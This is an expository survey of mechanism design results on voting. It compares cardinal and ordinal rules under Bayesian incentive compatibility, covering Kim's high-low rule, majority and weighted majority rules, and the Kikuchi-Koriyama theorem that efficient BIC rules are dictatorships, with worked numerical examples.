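The high-low rule resembles some familiar voting methods. Roger Myerson, in *Comparison of Scoring Rules in Poisson Voting Games* (2002), introduced what he called (A,B)-scoring rules for elections with three candidates. Each voter gives one candidate 1 point, another either A or B points, and the third 0, where A is at most B and both lie between 0 and 1. Kim lists four examples:

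- With A = B = 0, the method is plurality voting.
- With A = B = 1/2, it is the Borda count.
- With A = B = 1, it is negative voting, in which each voter opposes one candidate.
- With A = 0 and B = 1, it is approval voting.

The first three leave the voter no choice about how many points his second candidate gets, so they use only rankings. The high-low rule is the (A,B)-scoring rule with A = 0.354 and B = 0.854. With two voters, any A between 0 and 1/2 and any B below 1 give the same winners and ties as long as A + B is more than 1, so scores of 0.4 and 0.8 would do equally well.

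Run as a ballot, the rule is also less sensitive to the designer's errors about the prior. A designer who asks for utilities and applies a threshold of 0.707 has to know that this threshold is right. If voters instead choose whether to give their second candidate 0.4 or 0.8 points, they find the threshold themselves, as long as they know the distribution. For example, if the probability that u is below x is x² rather than x, voters in the symmetric equilibrium give the higher score when their u is above about 0.739.

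Kim reports that Adam Giles and Peter Postl studied the equilibria of (A,B)-scoring rules numerically and found that well-chosen scores give higher welfare than plurality, negative, Borda or approval voting.

### More voters and more alternatives

The two-voter example is a special case of a general theorem. In the 2013 version of the paper, Kim proves that some BIC cardinal rule achieves a higher total expected payoff than any ordinal rule under the following conditions:

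- There are at least three alternatives, and the environment is neutral.
- The voters' types are independent and have the same distribution.
- There are at least five voters.

A corollary also covers two or four voters, if the average value of a second choice is no higher than the midpoint between the average values of a first and a third choice. The uniform example meets this condition with equality, since both figures are 1/2. Neither result covers three voters. In the abstract of the 2017 published version, Kim again reports a BIC cardinal rule that does better than any ordinal rule, and adds numerical findings about the best BIC cardinal rules.

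With three alternatives, the proof generalises the high-low construction. For any threshold β between 0 and 1, the rule divides the voters with each ranking into a high group and a low group, and scores each group's second choice by the group's average utility for it. This rule gives the highest total payoff of all rules that use only voters' rankings and groups. Ordinal rules use even less information, so none of them can do better.

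The remaining step is to choose β so that voters are honest. Kim calculates how much a voter whose u is exactly β gains by reporting high instead of low. In the two-voter example, this gain is (2β² − 1)/12 for thresholds between 1/2 and 1. With β = 0.6 it is about −0.023, so some voters whom the rule counts as high would rather report low. With β = 0.8 it is about +0.023, so some voters whom the rule counts as low would rather report high. In general the gain is negative for thresholds near 0 and positive for thresholds near 1, so there is normally a β in between at which it is zero. The gain can also jump from negative to positive, because a small change in the scores may alter which alternative has the most points. Kim then randomizes between the two rules on either side of the jump, with probabilities that make the gain zero on average.

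With four or more alternatives, Kim's rule uses strength of preference only at profiles where all voters have the same top three alternatives, though the order may differ. At all other profiles it follows the best ordinal rule. Profiles with a shared top three can be extremely rare. With five voters and ten alternatives, there are 120 possible sets of three, and the chance that all five voters have the same one is about 1 in 207 million. The theorem guarantees some improvement over ordinal rules for any number of alternatives, but not necessarily a large one. Kim does not try to find the best BIC rule, which is hard to derive analytically.

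### Why scale and origin drop out

In these examples, every voter's best alternative has utility 1 and his worst has utility 0. If utilities may take any values, as in the model of Kikuchi and Koriyama, a designer might also want to give more influence to voters with more at stake, but BIC largely prevents this.

A proportional rule gives each alternative a probability equal to its share of the total utility that voters report, so a voter can gain by exaggerating. Suppose voter 1 values a, b and c at 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and voter 2 values them at 0, 0.25 and 0.5. If both report honestly, each alternative has a one-third chance, and voter 1's expected payoff is 0.25. If voter 1 doubles all his numbers, a wins with probability 4/9 and c with probability 2/9, and his expected payoff rises to about 0.306. Ehlers and colleagues prove that this rule is not strategyproof.

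The menu view explains why BIC rules cannot respond to a change that only rescales a voter's utilities. Voters with utilities (0.9, 0.45, 0) and (0.3, 0.15, 0) rank all lotteries the same way, so they have the same favourite on any menu, and a BIC rule must give it to both. The rule can treat them differently only if two lotteries tie for first place.

Such a tie occurs in the rule by Ehlers and colleagues that gives a voter with the ranking abc either (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) or (0, 3/4, 1/4), depending on whether he values b at less or more than halfway between a and c. If b is exactly halfway, he is indifferent between the lotteries, so the rule can use any criterion to choose one without giving him a reason to lie. In their example, it chooses the second lottery if his best and worst utilities differ by more than 1, and the first otherwise. Utilities of (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0.5, 0) then lead to different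 lotteries, although they represent the same preferences.

Ehlers and colleagues show that such exceptions are rare by using the convexity of the voter's payoff. Let W(U) be the expected payoff of a voter with utilities U under a BIC rule. For a fixed lottery q on the menu, the payoff U · q is a linear function of U. An honest voter gets the best lottery on the menu, so W is the maximum of many linear functions, which makes it convex. BIC also implies, for any two types U and V,

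> W(U) ≥ W(V) + (U − V) · q(V).

The right-hand side is the payoff that U would get from V's lottery. As a function of U, it equals W at V and never exceeds W. So wherever W has a well-defined slope, that slope is the list of interim probabilities. If the utility of a rises slightly, the voter's payoff rises at a rate equal to a's probability of winning.

Let U′ = αU + β, with α greater than 0. Since U′ and U rank lotteries the same way, W(U′) = αW(U) + β. Raising the utility of a by a small amount d at U′ changes W by α times as much as raising it by d/α at U, so W has the same slope at U and U′, which makes the interim probabilities equal too. Because W is convex, its slope is well defined except on a set of types of measure zero, where lotteries tie. Outside that set, interim probabilities under a BIC rule can't depend on the scale or origin of a voter's utilities.

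The result holds for any set of possible rankings, as long as every utility function that agrees with a possible ranking is also possible. It concerns only interim probabilities, so a rule may still respond to the scale of a voter's utilities at particular profiles if the effects cancel out on average. With two alternatives, the ranking determines a voter's utilities up to scale and origin, so strength of preference cannot affect interim probabilities.

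The 2016 paper states the result for any beliefs, including correlated ones, but its definition of BIC compares the interim probabilities of different types, each calculated from that type's own beliefs. This definition matches the usual one only if a voter's beliefs do not depend on his type. If they do, voters with utilities U and αU + β may have different beliefs about the other voters and so face different menus, and the argument above no longer applies.

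### Continuity and voters who hardly care

*Continuity and incentive compatibility in cardinal mechanisms*, a version of the paper published in 2020, contains both this result and a stronger one about continuity. If interim probabilities vary continuously with a voter's utilities within each ranking, the exceptions due to ties disappear, and scale and origin never matter. The relative value of the middle alternative may still matter, as in the one-voter example where the lotteries depend on s.

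The stronger result assumes uniform continuity. For any tolerance, such as one percentage point, there must be a single distance such that whenever two utility functions have the same ranking and are closer than that distance, their interim probabilities differ by no more than the tolerance. Ehlers and colleagues prove that a BIC rule with this property gives the same interim probabilities to all types with the same ranking, so on average the designer cannot use information about strength of preference.

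The proof scales the utilities down towards zero. In the one-voter example, a voter with utilities (1, 0.8, 0) gets b with probability 0.4, and one with utilities (1, 0.2, 0) gets b with probability 0.1. Multiplying both sets of utilities by 0.001 doesn't change the voters' preferences over lotteries, so it doesn't change their lotteries either. But the utilities now differ by only 0.0006, while the chances of b still differ by 30 percentage points. A small enough factor brings the utilities as close together as one likes, so uniform continuity requires the two lotteries to be the same.

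Whether the designer should accept this conclusion depends on how reasonable the condition is. Ehlers and colleagues argue that small changes in voters' reports should not change the outcome dramatically. If the outcome depends on tiny differences between reported numbers near zero, rounding or a careless ballot can change it, and the other voters bear the consequences.

Carroll calls uniform continuity a strong requirement and points out that a rule that also satisfied it across different rankings would have to be constant. This is again because of types close to complete indifference. Even a dictatorship violates the broader condition, because a dictator with utilities of (0.001, 0, 0) gets a and one with (0, 0.001, 0) gets b, although their utilities are almost equal. Ehlers and colleagues avoid this by allowing jumps between rankings, but their theorem still depends on the types that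 make the broader condition unreasonable.

The argument fails if nearly indifferent types are excluded. Suppose that every voter's best and worst alternatives differ in value by at least 0.1. In the one-voter example, changing each utility by at most 0.001 then changes each probability by at most one percentage point. The rule is uniformly continuous on this set of types and still responds to strength of preference.

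A designer can also avoid the problem without excluding anyone by having voters report only the value of b on a scale where a is 1 and c is 0. A voter who hardly cares about the outcome then gives the same kind of answer as one who cares a great deal, and an error of 0.01 in the answer changes no probability by more than about half a percentage point. The instability arises because the original ballot includes the scale of the utilities, which a BIC rule has to ignore anyway.

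The high-low rule fails an even weaker test, because its interim probabilities jump at the cut-off. A voter who moves from just below 0.707 to just above it raises the probability of his second choice from 0.274 to 0.476. The jump hardly affects his own payoff, since he is almost indifferent between the two lotteries, but it may matter to the other voter. Any BIC rule that divides the voters with one ranking into a finite number of groups and gives the groups different lotteries must have such a jump.

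Heo and Manjunath (2025), in *Ordinality in Random Allocation*, propose a milder condition, which requires continuity, but not uniform continuity, and only for normalised utilities. They prove that when three objects are allocated to three people by lottery, any rule that meets this condition and is efficient, strategyproof and non-bossy must depend only on rankings. A rule is non-bossy if nobody can change what others get without changing what they get themselves. Whether the result holds for more than three people is an open question. For BIC voting rules, the milder condition alone does not guarantee that a rule depends only on rankings, because the one-voter rule satisfies it.

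Carroll gives a different reason to collect only rankings. Voters may be unsure of their own attitudes to lotteries, and other voters may have information relevant to those attitudes. Carroll considers a designer whose goal depends only on strict rankings. If the designer can achieve this goal with honest voters, however their attitudes to lotteries depend on one another's information, Carroll proves that a rule that asks only for rankings can also achieve it. The argument does not apply to a designer who wants to maximise the total expected payoff, because that goal depends on strength of preference.

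## The case of two alternatives

Under Kim's high-low rule, voters can give up some chance of their favourite for a better chance of a compromise. With two alternatives there is no compromise, so they cannot make this exchange. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem does not extend to this case either, since majority rule is strategyproof and has no dictator. The remaining questions are how well a strategyproof rule can do, and whether a designer gains anything by requiring only that honesty be best for each voter on average.

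Suppose a group must choose between a reform and the status quo. Each voter values the status quo at 0 and the reform at v, which is positive for supporters and negative for opponents. Nobody is indifferent. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, show that an anonymous rule is strategyproof exactly when the probability of adopting the reform depends only on the number of supporters and never falls as that number rises. Majority rule meets this condition, as do random dictatorship with equal chances for all voters and qualified majority rules, which adopt the reform when at least a fixed number of voters support it.

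### Why strength of preference drops out

Bayesian incentive compatibility is almost as restrictive here. Let the voters' types be independent, and let q(v) be the interim probability of the reform when a voter reports v. Take two possible types of the same voter, v and w, that both support the reform. Neither may gain by imitating the other, so

> v · q(v) ≥ v · q(w) and w · q(w) ≥ w · q(v).

Since v and w are both positive, dividing by them gives q(v) ≥ q(w) and q(w) ≥ q(v), so the two probabilities are equal. For two opponents, dividing by a negative number reverses both inequalities, and the probabilities are again equal. Comparing a supporter with an opponent shows that the supporter's probability must be at least as high as the opponent's.

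A rule is Bayesian incentive compatible (BIC) exactly when, for each voter, the interim probability that the reform passes is a constant c⁺ across all his supporting types and a constant c⁻ across all his opposing types, with c⁺ at least as large as c⁻. A voter who strongly favours the reform therefore gets the same interim probability as one who barely favours it.

The condition restricts only averages, so the rule may still depend on strength of preference at particular profiles. In an example by Schmitz and Tröger, two voters each have a value of −2, −1, 1 or 2, all equally likely. The reform passes if both support it, passes with probability 1/2 if their reported values add up to zero, and fails otherwise. If a supporter reports 2, the reform passes whenever the other voter reports 1 or 2, and half the time when the other reports −2, so it passes with probability 5/8. If he reports 1,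 the even chance arises when the other reports −1 instead, and the probability is still 5/8. If an opponent reports either negative value, the reform passes with probability 1/8.

This rule is not strategyproof, since a voter with v = 2 who knows that the other reported −1 would report 1 to get an even chance of the reform passing. When the voters disagree, the reform passes a quarter of the time on average. A simpler rule ignores the sizes of the reports and adopts the reform with probability 1/4 whenever the voters disagree. It has the same interim probabilities and is strategyproof, so the designer gains nothing from the more complex rule.

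Averaging in this way turns any BIC rule into an ordinal one when types are independent. For each possible set of supporters, the new rule uses the average probability that the old rule gave the reform over all the strengths those voters might have reported. This leaves every c⁺ and c⁻ unchanged, and payoffs depend on nothing else. If a voter supports the reform with probability p, gains U⁺ on average when he does, and loses U⁻ on average when he does not, his ex ante expected payoff is

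> p · c⁺ · U⁺ − (1 − p) · c⁻ · U⁻.

Lang and Mishra (2022) show in *Symmetric reduced form voting* that when all voters also draw their types from the same distribution, every anonymous OBIC rule has the same interim probabilities as some strategyproof rule.

The equivalence can fail if the rule must be unanimous. Suppose three voters are each equally likely to support or oppose the reform, and the rule follows the minority unless all three agree, as in Mishra's counterexample. Whatever a voter reports, the reform passes with probability 1/2. A coin toss has the same interim probabilities and is strategyproof, but its result can contradict a unanimous vote. Lang and Mishra show that the minority rule is the only anonymous and unanimous rule with these probabilities.

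### Which majority rule is best

In the published version of *The (sub-)optimality of the majority rule*, Schmitz and Tröger (2012) compare rules by voters' ex ante expected payoffs. In their model, all voters have the same distribution of values, and a value of v is as likely as −v. Every voter therefore has the same expected payoff under an anonymous rule, so the comparison does not require weighing one person's utility against another's.

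In this setting p · U⁺ equals (1 − p) · U⁻, and the expected payoff is proportional to c⁺ − c⁻, the amount by which a voter's own report shifts the chance of the reform. With three voters and independent types, let q₀, q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the probabilities of the reform when 0, 1, 2 or 3 voters support it. The other two voters include no supporter with probability 1/4, one with probability 1/2 and two with probability 1/4. Hence

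> c⁺ = q₁/4 + q₂/2 + q₃/4 and c⁻ = q₀/4 + q₁/2 + q₂/4,

and the difference is (q₃ + q₂ − q₁ − q₀)/4. It is largest when q₃ and q₂ are 1 and the other two are 0, which is majority rule. The difference is then 1/2, compared with 1/3 under a random dictatorship. The same calculation works for any number of voters, and majority rule is the best anonymous BIC rule. It also remains every voter's favourite after he learns his type, among BIC rules that treat the voters alike and the alternatives alike.

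If gains and losses differ in size, the threshold changes. With k supporters among n voters, the reform is worth adopting when k · U⁺ exceeds (n − k) · U⁻. For example, with ten voters, if supporters gain U⁺ = 1 on average and opponents lose U⁻ = 3, the best anonymous rule requires eight votes.

Azrieli and Kim (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency and Weighted Majority Rules*, drop the assumption that voters are alike but keep types independent. The BIC rule with the highest total expected payoff is then a weighted majority rule, in which a voter's weight reflects how much he gains on average when his side wins. Azrieli (2015), in *The Price of "One Person, One Vote"*, derives the weights. The reform has a positive expected total value if the supporters' total average gains (U⁺) exceed the opponents' total average losses (U⁻). The rule therefore gives each voter a weight of U⁺ + U⁻ and adopts the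 reform when its supporters' total weight exceeds the sum of everyone's U⁻.

Suppose that three committee members stand to gain or lose 3, 2 and 2 on average. Any two outweigh the third, so the best rule is a simple majority. If the figures are 5, 2 and 2, the first member should decide alone. Under either rule, voting honestly is a dominant strategy, so again the designer loses nothing by requiring strategyproofness.

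Azrieli and Kim also find that a BIC rule is a weighted majority rule if and only if it is interim incentive efficient, meaning that no other BIC rule makes some type of some voter better off without making another type worse off. This standard is weaker than ex ante Pareto efficiency among all rules. Kikuchi and Koriyama show that only a dictatorship satisfies both BIC and the stronger standard, even with two alternatives. They also consider the case where voters score each alternative between 0 and 1, the group adds up the weighted scores, and no voter has more than half the weight. Each voter then does best to give one alternative 1 and the other 0, whatever the others do, so the scoring becomes a weighted majority vote.

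### When voters' preferences are correlated

Majority rule can do badly if a lone dissenter tends to care more than the people who outvote him. Schmitz and Tröger construct such a case with three voters and two situations, chosen by a coin toss. In one, each voter almost always has a value of −1 but has a small chance of having a value of 3. Other values are possible but matter little. In the other situation, the signs are reversed.

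When exactly one voter supports the reform, the values are most likely 3, −1 and −1. Their sum is 1, so the group would do better with the reform, but majority rule rejects it. A strategyproof rule cannot favour the smaller side, because the probability of adopting the reform must not fall as the reform gains supporters. The best anonymous strategyproof rule is to toss a coin unless the vote is unanimous.

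BIC allows the designer to use the minority rule described above, which always gives the lone dissenter his way and yields a higher expected payoff than the coin toss. As before, honesty is best under this rule when the other two voters are at least as likely to agree as to disagree. In either situation, each of them independently supports the reform with the same probability x, so they agree with probability x² + (1 − x)², which is at least 1/2.

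Here giving up strategyproofness raises payoffs, but the rule still uses only votes and no information about the strength of voters' preferences. Schmitz and Tröger call the rule fragile and leave open whether the best BIC rule for correlated types would ever require voters to report how much they care.

Majority rule can remain the best anonymous strategyproof rule even when voters' values are correlated. This holds if a voter with a higher value for the reform also thinks high values more likely among the others, in a precise sense that statisticians call affiliation. Majority rule may not be the best under priors under which members of a minority have more at stake.

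### Equal treatment of unequal voters

A weighted majority rule requires the organiser to assign weights to named people, and many groups forbid this. The United States Senate gives California and South Dakota two votes each, although a bill usually affects many more people in California. Azrieli defines the price of "one person, one vote" as the share of expected welfare that a group loses by counting all votes equally. If all voters are equally likely to support a proposal and each could gain as much as he could lose, this share rises as their stakes become more unequal.

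In 2025, Azrieli and colleagues asked whether a rule that depends on the values voters report, but not on who reports them, could recover some of this loss. Their example is a homeowners' association deciding on projects such as renovating a pool, where some members usually care much more than others. They assume that voters' types are independent.

For two voters the answer is no. Suppose each supports the reform with probability 1/2, and imagine two people who both draw their values from voter 1's distribution and report honestly. Each faces the reports that voter 2 would face, so on average each gets the reform with voter 2's probabilities, c⁺ when he supports it and c⁻ when he opposes it. Because the rule is anonymous, the probability of reform when they disagree does not depend on which of them supports it. Disagreements therefore contribute equally to c⁺ and c⁻ and cancel in c⁺ − c⁻.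 The difference comes only from cases in which they agree, which have probability 1/2, so it is at most 1/2.

The same bound holds for voter 1, no matter how much more he cares. Requiring both votes to pass the reform gives each voter an influence of exactly 1/2, and so does requiring only one. Azrieli and colleagues prove that one of these two rules is always optimal for two voters, whatever their probabilities of supporting the reform.

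With three voters, the reported values can help. In an example from Azrieli and colleagues, the possible values are −100, −1, 1 and 10. Voters 1 and 2 have high stakes, and each has a value of 10 or −100 with equal probability. Voter 3 has a value of 1 or −1 with equal probability. This is a limiting case, since each voter's set of possible values contains all four, but two of them have probability zero.

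If the rule can only count votes, it should require unanimity. When two of the three voters support the reform, their values are twice as likely to be 10, 1 and −100, totaling −89, as 10, 10 and −1, totaling 19. Under unanimity, the reform passes one time in eight, with an average total value of 21 when it passes, so the expected total payoff is 21/8.

The rule that Azrieli and colleagues propose adopts the reform when all three reports are positive, and also when the reports, in any order, are one of the following:

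- 10, 10 and −1;
- 1, 1 and −100;
- −100, −100 and −100.

If everyone is honest, only the combination 10, 10 and −1 occurs. It adds 19/8, for a total of 5. No rule could do better, because every honest profile except this one and 10, 10 and 1 has a negative total. The rule adopts the reform exactly when voters 1 and 2 both want it, as the best weighted majority rule would, but it doesn't require knowing who they are. The report of −1 identifies the opponent as the low-stakes voter.

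The other two combinations keep voters honest. To see how, consider the interim probability of the reform after each possible report.

| Report | Voter 1 or voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| −1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| −100 | 0 | 1/4 |

If voter 1 reports 10, the reform passes whenever voter 2 also reports 10. If he reports 1, it passes when the others report 10 and 1, and when they report −100 and 1. Either report gives the reform a 1/2 probability of passing. If the reform did not pass when the three reports are 1, 1 and −100, reporting 1 would give it a probability of only 1/4, and a high-stakes voter with the rare value of 1 would report 10 instead.

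Voter 3 faces a stronger temptation to misreport. If he opposes the reform and honestly reports −1, it passes when the others both report 10, which has probability 1/4. Reporting −100 instead would block the reform in that case, but would make it pass when the others both report −100, which is equally likely. He therefore gains nothing on average.

Each column of the table satisfies the BIC condition, because the probability of the reform depends only on whether the report is positive or negative. Voters 1 and 2, who have high stakes, can each shift this probability by 1/2, while voter 3 cannot shift it at all. The rule treats identical ballots identically, but the voters' influence differs because voter 3 faces two high-stakes voters and voters 1 and 2 each face only one.

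This is also why the earlier averaging argument fails. Averaging over strengths would give the reform probability 1 when only voters 1 and 2 support it, and probability 0 when only voters 1 and 3 do. The new rule would be ordinal but no longer anonymous, because it would treat two groups of the same size differently.

Azrieli and colleagues then give each of the unlikely values a small probability ε. They prove that there are anonymous BIC rules whose expected total payoff approaches 5 as ε goes to zero, while the payoff of the best ordinal anonymous rule approaches 21/8. The proof uses linear algebra and does not give the BIC rules explicitly. With larger stakes, the ratio between the two payoffs can come arbitrarily close to 2. Examples also exist for every larger number of voters, where the ratio can exceed 2.

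The gain depends on exact beliefs. If voters 1 and 2 each supported the reform with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, an opposing voter 3 would face a 0.36 chance of the reform if he reported −1 and only 0.16 if he claimed −100, so he would lie. Even under the original prior, he would claim −100 if he knew that the other two had reported 10. A designer who requires honesty to be each voter's best choice whatever the others report has to go back to counting votes.

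## Efficiency with Bayesian incentive compatibility still forces dictatorship

Majority rule with two alternatives and Kim's high-low rule with three are both Bayesian incentive compatible (BIC), and neither has a dictator. But both sometimes pick an alternative with a lower total payoff for the voters than another. Kikuchi and Koriyama proved in 2023 that some such loss is unavoidable. If voters cannot pay one another, an efficient BIC rule must be a dictatorship. Among the results for voters who judge a report by its average payoff, this one is the closest to the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem.

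### The theorem and its proof

The model has at least two voters and at least two alternatives, and each voter's payoff from each alternative lies between 0 and 1. The payoffs have a joint density with full support, so every region of possible payoffs has positive probability and any exact coincidence, such as a tie between two sums of payoffs, has probability zero. Payoffs may be correlated across voters, and their distribution may favour some alternatives or differ between voters.

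A rule is ex ante Pareto efficient if no other rule, whether BIC or not, raises one voter's ex ante expected payoff without lowering another's.

> A rule is ex ante Pareto efficient and BIC if and only if it is a dictatorship.

A dictatorship clearly has both properties. The proof of the converse has three steps.

**1. Efficient rules are weighted utilitarian.** Each rule gives a list of expected payoffs, one per voter. As with Kim's ordinally efficient rules, the achievable lists form a convex set, so an efficient list maximises some weighted sum, with weights λ₁, …, λₙ that are not negative and add up to 1. The expected weighted sum is an average over profiles. To maximise it, the rule must pick, at almost every profile, the alternative x with the largest value of

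> λ₁U₁(x) + λ₂U₂(x) + … + λₙUₙ(x),

where Uᵢ(x) is voter i's payoff from x. The converse also holds: every rule of this form is efficient, because ties have probability zero and all rules with the same weights therefore give the same payoffs.

**2. Some voter has a positive weight of at most one half.** If only one voter has a positive weight, he is a dictator. Otherwise at least two voters do, and they cannot both have more than half of the total.

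**3. That voter gains by exaggerating.** He reports 1 for his best alternative and 0 for his worst, and leaves his other reports unchanged. Suppose two voters have equal weights. Voter 1 values a, b and c at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, and voter 2 values them at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.65. Honest reports give totals of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.85, so c wins. If voter 1 instead reports 1, 0.5 and 0, the totals are 1.1, 0.8 and 0.65, so a wins.

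This lie can never hurt him. Raising the number for his favourite either changes nothing or makes it win, and lowering the number for his worst alternative either changes nothing or makes it lose. The lie can help when the other voters' reports leave his worst alternative narrowly ahead of his favourite. Since he has at most half the weight, the others together can offset any difference between his two reports, so full support gives such cases positive probability. By contrast, a voter with a weight of 0.8 who honestly reports 0.9 and 0.1 gives his favourite a lead of 0.64 over his worst alternative. The others can reduce this by at most 0.2, so he gains nothing by widening the gap between those two.

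This lie sometimes helps the voter and never hurts them, so it raises their average payoff under every prior the theorem allows. The proof therefore does not need independent types.

### Exaggeration in the two-voter example

The theorem does not cover Kim's example with two voters and three alternatives, in which every voter's best alternative is worth 1 to him and his worst is worth 0. Because these two values are fixed, a voter cannot exaggerate them. He can still misreport the value of his middle alternative, but this can lead to a worse outcome for him, so one has to calculate whether it raises his expected payoff.

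As before, all rankings are equally likely and the middle values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The rule picks the alternative with the largest sum of reported values and breaks ties uniformly at random. Voter 1 ranks a over b over c, values b at x and reports y. Voter 2 is honest and values his middle alternative at z.

| Voter 2's ranking | Winner | Voter 1's expected payoff | Average total payoff if both are honest |
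|---|---|---|---|
| abc | a | 1 | 2 |
| acb | a | 1 | 2 |
| bac | a if z > y, otherwise b | (1 − y) + xy | 5/3 |
| bca | b | x | 3/2 |
| cab | a | 1 | 3/2 |
| cba | b if y + z > 1, otherwise a or c, one half each | xy + (1 − y)/2 | 7/6 |

In the third row, the totals for a and b are 1 + z and 1 + y. The larger of two uniform numbers averages 2/3, so the larger total averages 5/3. In the last row, a and c each have a total of 1 and b has y + z. The larger of 1 and y + z averages 7/6.

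The last column adds up to 59/6, so with honest voters the rule yields 59/36, or 118/72. This is the highest total any rule could achieve. The high-low rule yields 117/72 and the Borda count yields 114/72.

The average of voter 1's payoffs over the six rows is

> 3/4 + x/6 + y(2x − 3/2)/6.

His report y appears only in the last term. He does best to report 1 if x is above 3/4, which makes the bracket positive, and 0 if x is below 3/4. A slightly higher y sometimes replaces a with b against the ranking bac, which lowers his payoff by 1 − x. Equally often it replaces the draw between a and c with b against the ranking cba, which raises his payoff by x − 1/2. The gain exceeds the loss only when x is above 3/4. A voter with x = 0.6, for example, expects 0.82 if he is honest and 0.85 if he claims that b is worth nothing to him.

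If both voters report only 0 or 1 for their middle alternatives, the rule becomes approval voting. The equilibrium of approval voting with a threshold of about 0.775 is also an equilibrium here, because against such an opponent any report between 0 and 1 does worse than the better of the two extremes. The total in this equilibrium is about 111.8/72, so a rule that would be ideal with honest voters does worse than the Borda count once they respond to its incentives.

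### Two voters with opposed rankings

Börgers and Postl (2009) had found the same conflict in a smaller setting in *Efficient compromising*. Two partners are choosing a restaurant. One prefers Italian to English and English to Chinese food, and the other has the opposite ranking. Both know this, but neither knows how much the other likes the English restaurant, which is the compromise. Each values it at some x between 0 and 1, and the two values are independent draws from the same distribution.

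If the partners have unequal weights, the efficient rule picks either the compromise or the favourite of the partner with the larger weight. The other partner's favourite never wins, so he loses nothing by asking for the compromise more often, and he claims that it is worth 1 to him.

With equal weights, the efficient rule picks the compromise when the two values add up to more than 1. Otherwise the Italian and Chinese restaurants tie, so the designer may choose between them in any way he likes, including one that depends on the reports. Börgers and Postl prove that no way of doing so makes the partners honest. The argument is easiest to follow for uniform values:

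1. A partner with value x gets the compromise with probability x, because the other's value exceeds 1 − x with that probability.
2. Under a BIC rule, his expected payoff rises with x at a rate equal to this probability. As x approaches 1 he gets the compromise almost for certain, and his payoff approaches 1. So his payoff at x must be (1 + x²)/2.
3. The compromise contributes x · x to this payoff. The rest, (1 − x²)/2, must be the probability that his favourite wins.
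4. On average over x, this probability is 1/3. The same holds for the other partner, and the compromise wins half the time. But 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/2 is 7/6, and probabilities cannot add up to more than 1.

The designer would have to promise the partners probabilities that add up to more than 1, which is impossible. Börgers and Postl show that this happens for every distribution with a density that is positive between 0 and 1.

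The same accounting shows that no way of breaking ties between a and c would make the utilitarian rule BIC in Kim's example, where the calculation assumed an even draw. For honesty to be optimal, a voter's favourite would have to win with probability x(1 − x), or 1/6 on average, when the rankings are opposed. The two favourites together would then win a third of the time and the compromise half the time, so the probabilities would add up to 5/6 instead of 1.

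Ehlers and colleagues extended the impossibility to any number of voters and alternatives, for voters whose beliefs about the others do not depend on their own types. They compare two types of one voter. The first values a at half the maximum and everything else at almost nothing, and the second has values that are all twice as large. A weighted utilitarian rule that gives positive weight to this voter and at least one other makes a more likely to win when he reports the larger values. But their continuity result implies that a BIC rule whose interim probabilities vary as smoothly as this rule's must treat the two types alike, so the utilitarian rule is not BIC. Kikuchi and Koriyama dropped the assumption that beliefs do not depend on types.

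### How the premises compare

| | Gibbard-Satterthwaite | Kikuchi and Koriyama |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty must be best | at every profile | on average, given the prior |
| Further requirement | every alternative can win | ex ante Pareto efficiency |
| Number of alternatives | at least three | at least two |
| Rules considered | pick one alternative for certain | may use utilities and lotteries |
| Preferences | every strict ranking is possible | joint density of payoffs with full support |

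Neither theorem implies the other. Kikuchi and Koriyama assume BIC, which is much weaker than strategyproofness, and efficiency, which is much stronger than unanimity. Unanimity determines the winner only at profiles where all voters have the same favourite, so strategyproofness has to rule out every non-dictatorial way of choosing a winner at the other profiles. Efficiency determines the winner at almost every profile of utilities once the designer has chosen the voters' weights, so BIC only has to exclude weights strictly between 0 and 1.

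The new theorem would be false if it assumed unanimity instead of efficiency. If all payoffs are independent and uniform, the Borda count with evenly broken ties is unanimous and BIC but has no dictator. Gibbard's 1977 result about lotteries that are Pareto optimal once voters know their types also uses a strong form of efficiency to reach an ordinary dictatorship, but it assumes strategyproofness instead of BIC.

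The conclusion holds even with two alternatives, where majority rule escapes the original theorem. Kikuchi and Koriyama (2022) prove this case in *The Winner-Take-All Dilemma*. They explain that an efficient rule must respond to how much voters care, whereas BIC lets each voter's interim probabilities depend only on which alternative that voter prefers.

They illustrate the loss with three American states. Florida and New York have 29 electoral votes each and Wyoming has 3, so any two states can outvote the third. Each state's margin for one of two candidates is uniform between −1 and 1, independently of the others. A state's payoff is the size of its margin if its preferred candidate wins, and minus that size if he loses. When every state gives all its votes to its own winner, each expects 0.25. If the sum of the states' margins decided the election instead, each would expect about 0.271.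 But no state will split its votes voluntarily, since giving them all to its own winner is a dominant strategy.

The impossibility also depends on full support. Suppose that two voters have opposed rankings and each values the compromise at either 0.2 or 0.9. The utilitarian rule with equal weights picks the compromise unless both report 0.2, in which case it draws evenly between their favourites. If one voter reports 0.9, the compromise wins whatever the other reports. If one reports 0.2, the other chooses between the compromise and a draw worth 0.5 to him. He prefers the draw if his value is 0.2 and the compromise if it is 0.9, so honesty is always best and the rule is strategyproof. It is also efficient, and neither voter is a dictator. The impossibility returns when all values between 0 and 1 are possible, because some voters are then close enough to a point where the rule's choice changes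 to gain from a small lie.

### Efficiency among the rules that voters will answer honestly

In Kim's example, the theorem's standard of efficiency awkwardly favors a dictatorship over a rule with a higher total payoff. The dictatorship is ex ante Pareto efficient, with a total of 108/72, because any change would make the dictator worse off. The high-low rule has a total of 117/72 but is inefficient, because the utilitarian rule would give each voter 59/72 instead of 58.5/72 if voters were honest. Voters will not be honest under the utilitarian rule, and by the revelation principle no other procedure can achieve the same result in equilibrium.

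Economists who follow Holmstrom and Myerson therefore distinguish two standards. Classical efficiency compares a rule with all others, while incentive efficiency compares it only with other incentive-compatible rules. Myerson defends the second standard with an example of a mediated sale. If the price is always halfway between the two reported values, a seller who values the object at $0 expects to gain $30 by reporting honestly and $45 by claiming $80. The best plan that treats the traders symmetrically and keeps them honest has a 1/12 chance of having to refuse a sale that would benefit both. This plan is inefficient by the classical standard, but no plan that keeps the traders honest does better for both.

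Under this standard, the best rule need not be a dictatorship. In Kim's example, the highest total among BIC rules is at least 117/72, which is more than any dictatorship yields. With two alternatives and independent types, the best BIC rules are weighted majority rules.

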